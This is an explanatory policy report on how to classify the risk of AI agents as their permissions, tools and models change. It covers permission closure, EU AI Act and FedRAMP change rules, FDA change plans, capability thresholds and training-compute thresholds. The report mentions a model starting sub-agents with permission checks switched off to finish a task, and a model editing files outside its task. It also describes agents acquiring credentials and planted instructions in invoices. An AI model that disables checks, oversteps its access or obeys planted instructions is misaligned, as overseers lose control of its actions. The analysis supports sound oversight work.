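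Shortening the tool list may not lower the bound much. One of the 43 visible tools was a shell, which runs whatever commands the agent writes. For each of the ten effects, Takashita removed every other tool that produced it, and the shell could still produce five of them. The other five needed a credential the shell didn't have. Franco and Gershenson note more generally that a list of approved tools gives little protection once it includes a program that runs other programs, because the dangerous program can arrive as data. A company that wants a lower risk class for such an agent would therefore do better to remove credentials than tools by name.

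### Tools and services that the reviewer has never seen

The closure calculation requires a closed system, in which the reviewer knows every subject, object and command, and no command changes later. An agent that can discover tools while it runs is an open system. In Takashita's inventory, 100 of the 143 tools appeared only after the agent searched for them. Those 100 added no new class of effect, because the shell and the other visible tools already covered every class. If an invoice agent has no shell, a newly discovered tool could add a new class of effect.

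A reviewer can deal with unseen tools in two consistent ways. They can assume that an unseen tool may do anything, which puts every agent that can add tools in the highest class. Or they can require the company to block each new tool until someone has added it to the graph and repeated the calculation. The calculation takes little effort, and most of the work is finding out what the tool actually does and what it connects to.

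Outside providers create a similar problem when they change their defaults. Suppose the company fixed the cloud job's account before approving the agent, and the cloud provider later attaches a more powerful account to new jobs. The agent's row in the matrix stays the same, but the command for starting a job now runs it under the more powerful account. The reviewer's calculation was correct when the agent was approved, but it is now out of date.

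Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe how the same authorised request for a cloud machine can return one with a narrow right to read data or one attached to an account with much broader access. They prove that because the transaction record can be identical in both cases, a check limited to that record can't reliably determine whether the new machine is acceptable.

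Zhu and Wang's design quarantines every new resource until a program has worked out from the provider's records what the resource can do. If a record leaves something unclear, the program must assume the worst value consistent with the evidence or refuse the resource. In tests on cases that Zhu and Wang prepared, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The design covers only types of resource that someone has described in advance, and they say it doesn't solve the general problem from 1976.

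Some platforms limit the permissions that new resources can get. Amazon's cloud requires one permission to start a machine and another to give it a particular role. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, lets a user create a role only with permissions that the user already has. If every way of creating a job or a sub-agent followed the Kubernetes rule, the reviewer's upper bound would hold however many the agent created, because together they could reach only what the agent could already reach.

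### Permissions that are dangerous only together

The number of combinations that a reviewer might have to check grows very quickly with the number of permissions.

| | 10 permissions | 20 permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 45 | 190 |
| Groups of three | 120 | 1,140 |
| All groups of two or more | 1,013 | 1,048,555 |

At one minute each, a reviewer could check the 190 possible pairs of 20 permissions in about three hours, but checking combinations of any size would take two years without a break.

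The reviewer often doesn't have to check them separately. In Spera's calculation, adding a permission can never shrink the closure. If the closure of all 20 permissions contains nothing unacceptable, neither does the closure of any smaller group, so one calculation covers all million groups. The number of groups matters when the full set is unacceptable and the company wants to know which parts of it an agent may safely have. Zhu and Wang give the example of a policy that lets an agent read sensitive data or publish to the outside world, but not both.

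Two agents that were approved separately may still be unsafe together. Spera proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden result together even if neither can reach it alone. In the smallest example, each agent has one of the two ingredients that the result needs. Such dependencies are common in ordinary work. Spera found them in 42.6 per cent of the multi-tool runs in a sample from two public benchmarks, though most were presumably harmless. If the invoice agent's sub-agent has permissions of its own, the reviewer therefore has to calculate the closure of both agents' combined permissions.

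A company can also write a list of forbidden pairs, which software enforces while the agent runs. Muruaga needed only three to nine pairs for each setting tested, because the list grows with the number of outcomes to prevent, not the number of tools. With the complete list, none of 544 simulated attempts to steal data succeeded, but 39.9 per cent did after Muruaga removed one pair. A list of pairs can also miss attacks that need three steps, such as reading a document, copying it into another file and then sending it to a colleague's account.

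Any such list also goes out of date when the agent gets a new tool. When the user connects the supplier portal, the invoice agent goes from four permissions to five, and the number of possible pairs rises from six to ten. With one of the four new pairs, reading purchase orders and writing to the portal, the agent could show one supplier the prices the company pays another.

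## What do current rules require when an approved system changes?

Once the user connects the supplier portal, the reviewer's calculation is out of date. A careful company would repeat it, but current rules may not require this. The EU AI Act and FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government certifies cloud services for its agencies, both have rules for changes after approval. These rules work best for changes that the system's supplier plans and then releases.

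### How the EU decides which systems are high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as certain machines, and others because Annex III of the Act lists their intended purpose. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

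A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider, usually the company that developed it, says it is meant for. The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation all count as evidence of that purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, the intended purpose alone determines whether a system falls under Annex III. The provider has to settle that purpose before the system goes on the market. A provider can then claim an exemption for a system that does only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless it profiles people.

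This class differs in kind from the one the invoice agent received, which depended mainly on a person releasing each payment. Under the European Commission draft, human involvement can't change a system's purpose, so it affects the class only as evidence for the exemption. Permissions matter only as a sign of what the provider means the system to do. An agent that can only read invoices and one that can pay them get the same class if both exist to process invoices.

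The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. In July, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to an update that month to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

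The guidelines aren't final either. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported that the Commission's consultation on them closed on 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) predicted that the Commission would adopt a final version by the end of the year, but apparently it hadn't by early December. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

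### General-purpose systems and linked agents

Many companies buy a general agent and tell it to handle invoices. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, and the system will be high-risk. Excluding such a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the product doing it, for example ranking job applicants.

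The risk class of a general agent can therefore depend on how its seller advertises it. Two companies might sell agents with the same model and tools, but only the one that advertised its agent for hiring would have a high-risk system. This makes some sense for a product law, since buyers rely on what sellers promise, but the class gives a company little help in deciding how closely to watch a particular agent on a given day.

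The draft also requires a provider to assess several parts as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, or if together they serve a purpose in Annex III. The Commission wants to stop providers from escaping the high-risk class by splitting a system into parts that look harmless, and it extends the rule to agents that coordinate through linked actions. For example, the provider of a hiring agent can't avoid the class by having one sub-agent read applications and another score them. A part can be left out if it is genuinely separable and doesn't contribute to the decision.

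This is a sensible answer to the problem from the previous section, that two agents can be safe separately and unsafe together. But it covers only agents that jointly serve an intended high-risk purpose. The provider also makes the assessment before the system goes on the market, long before an agent in use starts an unplanned sub-agent.

The European Commission has published little else about agents. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents aren't a separate legal category, that the existing definitions cover them, and that the Commission's thinking on them is "only preliminary."

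### When a change requires a new EU assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. Article 3(23) then defines a substantial modification as a later change with two features:

- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment; and
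- it either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or modifies the purpose that the provider assessed.

Under the EU AI Act, a substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, traces the idea of a substantial change to older EU law on product safety. As a rule of thumb, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, if it either creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and if it requires new protective measures. The manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on parts the change didn't affect. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members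 include Apple and Microsoft, and favours leaving routine updates out of the regime.

In one of Schnurr's hypothetical cases, a retailer buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis. If the provider hadn't anticipated any of these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification. In a harder variant, the retailer only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a settings page that the vendor supplied. The code and training data stay the same, but different people now get interviews. Changes to an agent's permissions often resemble this settings change, because the product was built to let users add connections.

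Schnurr says that new external tools can alter a system's risk, as can new data sources, changed filters and changes in who oversees the system, and recommends that official guidance name these changes. So the legal test can cover a new tool, at least for a high-risk system, but it is not settled how large the effect on compliance has to be. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification (Future of Life Institute, *Article 96*), and Schnurr's paper is meant to inform them.

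The European Commission's *Article 43* also makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial if the provider determined them beforehand and recorded them in the technical documentation. The wording in the Commission's online copy predates the Digital Omnibus, which amended this article, so the details may have changed.

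It is unclear whether the exception covers agents. The model inside an agent usually stays fixed while the agent works, but the agent's memory, tools and access change. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which could include an agent taking notes on its earlier tasks, but receiving a payment credential is harder to describe as learning.

### When the user becomes the provider

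An organisation that uses an AI system is its deployer, and a deployer has lighter duties than a provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of these things:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system;
- makes a substantial modification to it, and it remains high-risk; or
- changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

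The deployer then has to carry out the conformity assessment itself. The original provider must give it information and technical access, unless the provider had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

The people who assess a system may never speak to the people who later change it. Schnurr finds no direct requirement that a company modifying a system tell the original provider. The provider often can't find out for itself either, because a company that sells access to a general system over the internet may have thousands of customers and little idea what each has built.

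An agent can also end up performing a high-risk use without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a manager tells a general office agent to arrange staffing for a new shop, and the agent finds a folder of applications and ranks them. Ranking applicants is a high-risk purpose, but the provider never intended it and the manager never explicitly asked for it. Schnurr thinks that Article 25 suits such cases badly because it was written for deliberate choices about how to use a system, and asks the Commission to say who is responsible.

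### Changes that nobody can trace

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents under EU Law* that some agents can't lawfully be sold as high-risk systems at present. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions "adaptiveness after deployment." For an agent, they take this to include three kinds of change during use: learning from the material in its prompt, accumulating memories, and adjusting its behaviour to feedback. None of these needs a software release. They call the gradual result runtime behavioural drift. The legal difficulty is to tell when this drift is adaptation that the provider anticipated and when it has become a substantial modification.

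The legal test is difficult to apply because it requires a comparison. Suppose a recruitment agent keeps notes on the applicants managers turned down, and over some months the notes lead it to rank people with career gaps a little lower each time. To apply Article 3(23), the provider has to know how the agent ranked such people when it was assessed, how it ranks them now, and whether the assessment allowed for a difference of that size and kind.

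If the agent's logs don't show which notes affected which ranking, the provider can't complete the comparison. It might notice that fewer people with career gaps reach the shortlist, but it couldn't tell whether the notes, a new version of the model, or a different group of applicants had caused this. It would therefore have no good grounds for deciding whether a substantial modification had occurred.

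A provider that lacks this record and can't reconstruct why a high-risk system's behaviour changed will also struggle to show that it meets the Act's other requirements, such as keeping logs, managing risks and allowing people to oversee the system effectively. Nannini and colleagues therefore conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act."

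This conclusion applies only to "untraceable" drift, which narrows it a good deal. A provider could store every version of the agent's memory, rerun a fixed set of test applications against it each week, and record which memories the agent loaded before each ranking. Drift would still happen, but the provider could measure it and compare it with the limits in the original assessment. The conclusion also doesn't cover agents whose purpose isn't high-risk, including most invoice agents.

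### Could the provider have foreseen it?

A provider can reasonably argue that Article 3(23) covers only changes it didn't foresee. If the documentation lists thirty tools and the provider tested the agent with all of them, the agent doesn't change when it switches between them, because the provider has already assessed that behavior. Schnurr's reading supports this argument, because the initial assessment is the reference point for every later comparison, and providers can choose how much it covers.

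The reply is convincing for a fixed catalogue. The provider can also run the closure calculation once for all thirty tools and put the result in the documentation.

Assessing tool changes in advance works less well when the tool catalogue isn't fixed. Users can connect tools that aren't in it, and the operator of a remote tool server can rewrite a tool that is. A provider might try to cover these cases by writing "any tool the user connects" in the documentation. It would then have foreseen that some change would come, but it couldn't have tested for it. On a sensible reading, "foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" should mean that the provider assessed the change's effect and didn't just mention the possibility, though no court has ruled on this yet.

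Such a document might also go unchallenged until something went wrong. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. Market surveillance authorities can check the result later.

The reply also doesn't help with drift in the agent's memory. The recruitment agent in the example used no new tools, and its permissions stayed the same for months. A tested catalogue deals with changes in what an agent can reach, but Nannini and colleagues' conclusion is about changes in how it behaves.

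Their practical advice, which suits both problems, is that providers should start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people affected, and keep the agent's privileges to a minimum using controls outside the model.

Small changes can also add up. A provider might add one tool a week, each too minor to count as a substantial modification, and have a very different agent after a year. An agent that connects tools by itself might make as many changes in an afternoon. Schnurr suggests that the Commission could require periodic checks on whether a series of updates amounts to a substantial modification, though this would raise compliance costs.

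In another of Schnurr's invented cases, a change to one system can cause harm through another. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, and the first gives each surgical patient a risk score. Its vendor improves the score under a plan declared in advance, so the change does not count as a substantial modification. But a later system uses the score to set the sensitivity of its alarms, and that system's vendor tested it with the old scores. It may now miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it.

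### The supplier portal under the EU rules

How the EU rules apply to the invoice agent depends first on whether it was high-risk when the user connected the portal. Annex III doesn't list invoice processing. Nannini and colleagues' survey includes an agent that extracts data from invoices, checks it against purchase orders and triggers payment. They note that data protection law applies to that agent, and that it becomes high-risk under the AI Act if it judges creditworthiness. The invoice agent is therefore outside the high-risk class unless a vendor sold it as a general-purpose product without excluding high-risk uses.

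The AI Act's rule on substantial modification applies only to systems that are already high-risk, so it doesn't apply here. A new assessment could still be required if the user had changed the agent's purpose to a high-risk one, but writing to a supplier portal is still part of handling invoices. The portal, the cloud job, the sub-agent and the planted invoice therefore trigger no new assessment under the Act. By the end of the task, the agent can make payments that no person has released, but its legal class hasn't changed.

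A much less dangerous change could alter the class. Suppose the portal gave the agent only read access, and the user asked it which suppliers were creditworthy enough to pay in advance. If all the suppliers were companies, the agent would stay outside the high-risk class, because the Annex III entry on creditworthiness covers only natural persons. The Commission's draft counts sole traders as natural persons, although one of its examples excludes a system that rates an unincorporated business using only business data. If the agent looked at a sole trader's personal finances, it would probably become high-risk, and the user's employer would become its provider.

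This is consistent with the Act's purpose, which is to protect people from unfair or unsafe decisions about them. A company that loses money through its own invoice agent is mostly the victim of its own carelessness. But companies therefore can't use the EU class to tell whether an agent's access has become dangerous.

If the agent had been high-risk from the start, a new tool with write access could well affect its compliance with the requirements on cybersecurity and human oversight. If the provider had listed and tested this portal, the change would count as foreseen. If not, the change might be a substantial modification, and the employee's click would have made the company the provider of the modified system.

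### FedRAMP's rules for changes

FedRAMP certifies cloud services so that US federal agencies don't each have to start a security review from scratch. Until this year, certified providers generally had to ask for approval before making a significant change. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that providers could give notice instead, though the new process was optional at that point. The old process was one of the main reasons companies built separate government versions of their products, which then missed out on improvements.

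*Significant Change Notification* (2026) became part of FedRAMP's consolidated rules in June. It applies to existing certifications from 1 January 2027, with some grace periods, and providers may adopt it earlier. A provider first decides whether a change is significant. If it is, the provider checks four categories in a fixed order and stops at the first one that fits.

| Category, in order | What the provider does | Examples |
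|---|---|---|
| Change of certification class | Gets a new assessment | Raising the security level of the entire service |
| Routine recurring | Gives no formal notice | Refreshing access tokens, adding capacity, updating firewall rules |
| Transformative | Gives notice 30 and again 10 business days before starting, within 5 days after finishing, and within 5 days after checking the result | Moving to another data centre, adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way |
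| Adaptive | Gives notice within 10 business days after finishing | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services |

The adaptive category comes last because it covers all remaining changes, and FedRAMP expects most changes that don't happen regularly to fall into it. In an emergency, a provider may make even a transformative change before sending the paperwork. Providers must keep records of how they classified each change, and FedRAMP can ask to see them.

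The categories are more useful for agents than the EU test in one respect, since a new connection to a third-party service can count even if the product's purpose stays the same. However, they sort changes by the type of engineering work, and some of an agent's most important changes look routine. Refreshing a token is routine, but the previous sections described tokens that had more scopes after a refresh. Adding capacity is routine too, and the invoice agent's cloud job added capacity but also had access to the company's secrets. A careful provider would notice the difference and classify such a change higher, while one that relied on the examples might not.

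### Who made the change?

Suppose a federal agency uses the invoice agent as a certified cloud service. If the provider connects the supplier portal for all its customers, it has to decide which category the change belongs to. The change is probably transformative, because it integrates a third-party service that affects federal data in a new way. It isn't routine, and it leaves the certification class the same. The provider would have to announce it 30 business days, or about six weeks, before starting.

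If an employee of the agency connects the same portal, none of this happens. FedRAMP's change rules apply to providers, and the provider hasn't changed its product, which already had a button for connecting tools. The agent gets the same access as it would if the provider had made the change, but without the six weeks' notice.

Under FedRAMP's *Ongoing Agency Authorization*, the agency must still manage its own settings and accounts, review logs and keep its system within the level of risk it accepted. FedRAMP also tells agencies to monitor the provider's process for making changes rather than try to approve each change. This is reasonable advice for a cloud provider with a competent engineering team, but when an agent changes its own access, there may be no such process to monitor.

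The required content of a FedRAMP notice is a bigger obstacle than the deadline. Notices must be machine-readable, and the deadlines for adaptive changes are outer limits, so a provider could build a system that reports each new connection within a second. But every notice must also include an analysis of the effect on business or security, and the name and title of the person who approved the change. When an agent requests a token with broader permissions halfway through a task, nobody has approved the change unless the provider builds in a pause for someone to decide.

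The EU rules have a similar gap. They assign duties to whoever modifies a system, and for an agent this could be the provider who made a connection possible, the employee who clicked the button to connect it, or the company that let employees do so. If the agent gained access with a credential it found in a file, nobody may count as having modified the system. Holding the provider responsible for everything its product permits would push providers to remove the button. The rules could instead hold the deployer responsible, but it often knows less about the product than the provider does. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle some of these questions.

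More specific US guidance on agents is coming slowly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a large catalogue of security controls that federal agencies use, and is writing overlays that select and adapt those controls for particular kinds of systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* includes plans for one overlay on single agents and another on groups of agents. As of 20 October 2026, the project had released a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, the kind used in credit scoring, but listed no draft for agents.

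### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators faced a similar problem earlier. Manufacturers wanted to keep improving the AI in their devices, but a new review for each update would have taken months. Since a 2022 change in the law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without applying again, as long as the device stays within its intended use.

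Under the FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer should describe in a plan the specific changes it expects to make and how it will develop and test each one, including the results a change must achieve before it reaches patients. The plan should also assess the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

Such a plan is an approved envelope, a stated outer limit within which changes need no new approval. It resembles the planned changes in the EU's Article 43, but an FDA reviewer reads the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, whereas the provider of a high-risk recruitment system in the EU mostly judges its own planned changes.

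A company could write a similar plan for the invoice agent, although no regulator would require one. For the supplier portal, it might read as follows:

1. **Permitted change.** A user may connect any of three named supplier portals. The agent may update delivery dates and reply to queries there, but it may not change bank details.
2. **Test.** Before the first real use, the agent processes 200 old invoices against a copy of the portal. Twenty of them contain planted instructions. If the agent tries to change a bank detail or reveals another supplier's prices even once, the portal stays disconnected.
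3. **Effect on other permissions.** Software repeats the closure calculation with the portal included, and a person must approve the connection if the agent could now reach anything new that moves money.

With automated tests, the user might wait twenty minutes for the portal, which most people would accept for a tool they will use for years. Automated testing is different from asking a committee, and it also gives the company a record of who allowed what.

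The FDA's method for medical devices only partly applies to AI agents because it relies on a gap between making a change and using it. The manufacturer retrains the model, tests it and only then releases it. When an agent reads a password, its effective authority changes immediately, leaving no time for a test. A plan can therefore govern changes that can be checked before they take effect, such as connecting a tool or starting a job. For other changes, it can only set limits that software enforces from the start.

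Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, takes roughly this approach. It advises organisations to assess an agent's risks before deployment and limit them, partly by restricting the tools and data it can use and how much it may do alone. Organisations should also decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, such as those that are hard to reverse, then introduce the agent gradually and keep monitoring it.

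This fits the invoice agent much better than a class based on purpose, because the reviewer would have had to consider what the agent could write to and whether anyone could undo its changes. However, the framework is voluntary and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Its value also depends on how well someone sets the limits on the first day. A reviewer who wrote that the agent "may start text-recognition jobs" would have restricted its tools, as the framework recommends, but would still have allowed the service account that came with the job.

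## Can agents be classified by what the model is able to do?

A company could classify an agent by its model's abilities instead of its permissions. The largest AI developers already do this for the worst harms they can foresee, such as help with biological weapons. Some laws do it indirectly, based on how much computation was used to train the model. The resulting class is stable, but it doesn't reflect any danger added by new access.

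### How developers test for dangerous abilities

A developer starts with a harm, works out which ability a model would need to contribute to it, and tests for that ability. A capability threshold is the level of that ability at which the developer promises stronger protections. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy and publishes the test results in a system card, a report that accompanies each new model.

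Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) includes decisions on two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new type of weapon that could do such damage.

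For several of the tests, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what it could do.

| Test | Level that Anthropic would find notable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that passes suppliers' screening | All five criteria for all ten pathogens | All five for one pathogen |
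| Experts' ratings of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | 4 means help like a world-leading expert's | Median of 2 in biology |

In another exercise, five teams of biologists and language-model experts had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is some evidence that the model can replace specialists, at least for defensive work.

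Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.1 had reached only CB-1, because the model produced few new ideas, judged strategy poorly, was badly calibrated on technical matters and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic acknowledged some uncertainty about this decision and gave the model the same expanded biology safeguards as its predecessor.

This decision involves a lot of judgement. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence and found that most of it came from exercises with people, not automated tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the next version hasn't reached CB-2 either, but asks what results would have crossed the threshold. In one exercise with that version, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for a model from September. A reader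 can't tell whether an estimate of 30 days would have changed the class.

The threshold can change too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to concern helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", until Anthropic rewrote it to focus on replacing specialists and called the change a clarification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists an updated threshold for automating AI research. Anyone relying on a model's class therefore needs to know which version of the policy the class is based on.

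### Why ability might be the right thing to classify

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while an agent works, even if the agent gains ten permissions in an afternoon. A risk class based on the weights therefore doesn't need constant revision.

A model's ability also limits what an agent can do with a permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model had become better at finding security holes in software but was still far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. With the same access to a vulnerable server, an agent running Mythos 5 could do more damage than one running Opus 5.

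A third advantage is that developers can test a model's abilities before anyone buys the product, without knowing anything about the customer's systems. A company with twenty employees can't hire biologists to test a model, but it can read the developer's system card. It would also have trouble testing the agent with every permission it might get.

The second argument is strong for harms that are difficult to cause, such as developing a weapon or breaking into a well-defended network, but much weaker for the invoice agent. Once the agent has the payment credential, sending money to the wrong account may take a single request, and any model that can process invoices can probably make it. Lack of access is what prevents most office agents from causing serious harm, so a limit on ability doesn't help much.

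The first argument applies to a particular model, but the model an agent runs on often changes. Anthropic launched Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 between 9 June and 9 November 2026, or one about every 38 days. Some were large improvements. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific tasks for agents, Fable 5 scored 24.7 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 per cent twelve weeks later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1, released only three weeks earlier, on many tests.

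A change of model is easy to define, and a company can require a review before switching. An approval based on what the model can do should therefore name the exact version and forbid automatic upgrades. The review may become less reliable, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

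### How tools and reasoning affect the score

Testers can't measure a model's ability without choosing conditions, such as which tools it has and how long it may reason. Anthropic published scores for the same models under different conditions.

| Test | Model | Lower setting | Higher setting | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard academic questions | Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% without tools | 65.0% with tools | 4.1 |
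| Humanity's Last Exam | Opus 5 | 56.6% without tools | 63.6% with tools | 7.0 |
| ArXivMath, research-level mathematics | Mythos 5.1 | 91.3% without tools | 93.9% with tools | 2.6 |
| CursorBench, everyday programming tasks | Fable 5.1 | 68.0% at medium effort | 73.4% at maximum effort | 5.4 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 5 with tools beat the newer Mythos 5.1 without them. If only the Opus agent had tools, a buyer who ranked the two agents by their models' scores without tools would get the order wrong. Connecting a tool can therefore affect an agent's ability as much as replacing its model.

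These gains from tools are fairly small because the models can answer most of the questions without them. Tools matter much more for actions such as moving money, which a model can't do without access to them.

Longer reasoning can also lead a model to make changes outside its task. On FrontierCode, a programming test, Fable 5.1 solved more tasks when it reasoned for longer, but its overall score fell when effort was set above medium because it started making small changes to files outside the task. The graders count any such change as a failure. For an agent with write access, the effort setting can therefore affect which files it changes as well as how well it does the task.

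The weapons tests have the same limitation. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 generally had extended reasoning, web search and research tools, so the result applies to the model with that setup. If a laboratory connected the model to specialised design software, the testers' result wouldn't cover that combination. In the exercise with the next version, some teams had trouble with the surrounding products and tools, which suggests that the same model might have produced better plans with better software.

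### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions in those fields.

A classification by ability must put both in the same class. But Anthropic evidently thinks they would pose different risks if the general public could use them, since it releases only one to everyone. The difference comes from the safeguards and from who gets access.

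It would be reasonable to give Fable a lower class because its users can't reach all of the model's abilities. But the class would then depend on safeguards, which the vendor can change at any time, so it would lose much of the stability that made ability an attractive basis for classification. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology. A company that had approved Fable 5 in July was then using a less restricted product, even if it had changed nothing itself.

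Safeguards can also lower scores on ordinary work. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos scored 60.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, while Fable scored 55.8 per cent. The standard error of each score was up to 2 points, so chance may explain some of the gap. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

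### When a sub-agent runs another model

An agent can start a sub-agent that runs a different model, perhaps because a cheaper one is good enough for a simple step. The main agent's class then gives no information about the sub-agent's abilities.

Some products already switch models without the user choosing to. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when Fable 5's safeguards block a query, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. If so, a reviewer who looked only at the main model would have missed all of them.

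A weaker model isn't necessarily safer. At its release, Mythos 5.1 was the Anthropic model most resistant to prompt injection on an outside benchmark. If an agent running Mythos 5.1 had passed its invoices to a sub-agent running an earlier Claude model, the sub-agent would probably have been easier to trick. A ranking by ability would still have put the sub-agent in a lower risk class.

If an agent can start other models, a company can list the ones it may start. The company should then base the agent's class on the most capable model on the list, but judge resistance to planted instructions by the least resistant one. This works only if software enforces the list. Anthropic found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 had started sub-agents with permission checks switched off, apparently to finish the user's task.

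### Training compute as a legal stand-in

Ability tests are slow and open to dispute, so legislators looked for a simpler number. They chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. A common estimate for the main stage of training is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or about 10²⁶ operations. The developer can work this out before training begins, and models with more compute have usually been more able.

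The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the totals are below 10²⁶ even though they include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. But Anthropic said "most", and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the Fable and Mythos models may have used more.

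A law that starts at 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute can therefore miss some very capable models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion in remarks reported in IT之家's Chinese news article *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, and wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

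The disclosure is a smaller problem for the EU threshold, since a model can use much less than 10²⁶ operations and still be above 10²⁵. But any fixed number will become outdated if training keeps getting more efficient. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A level that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

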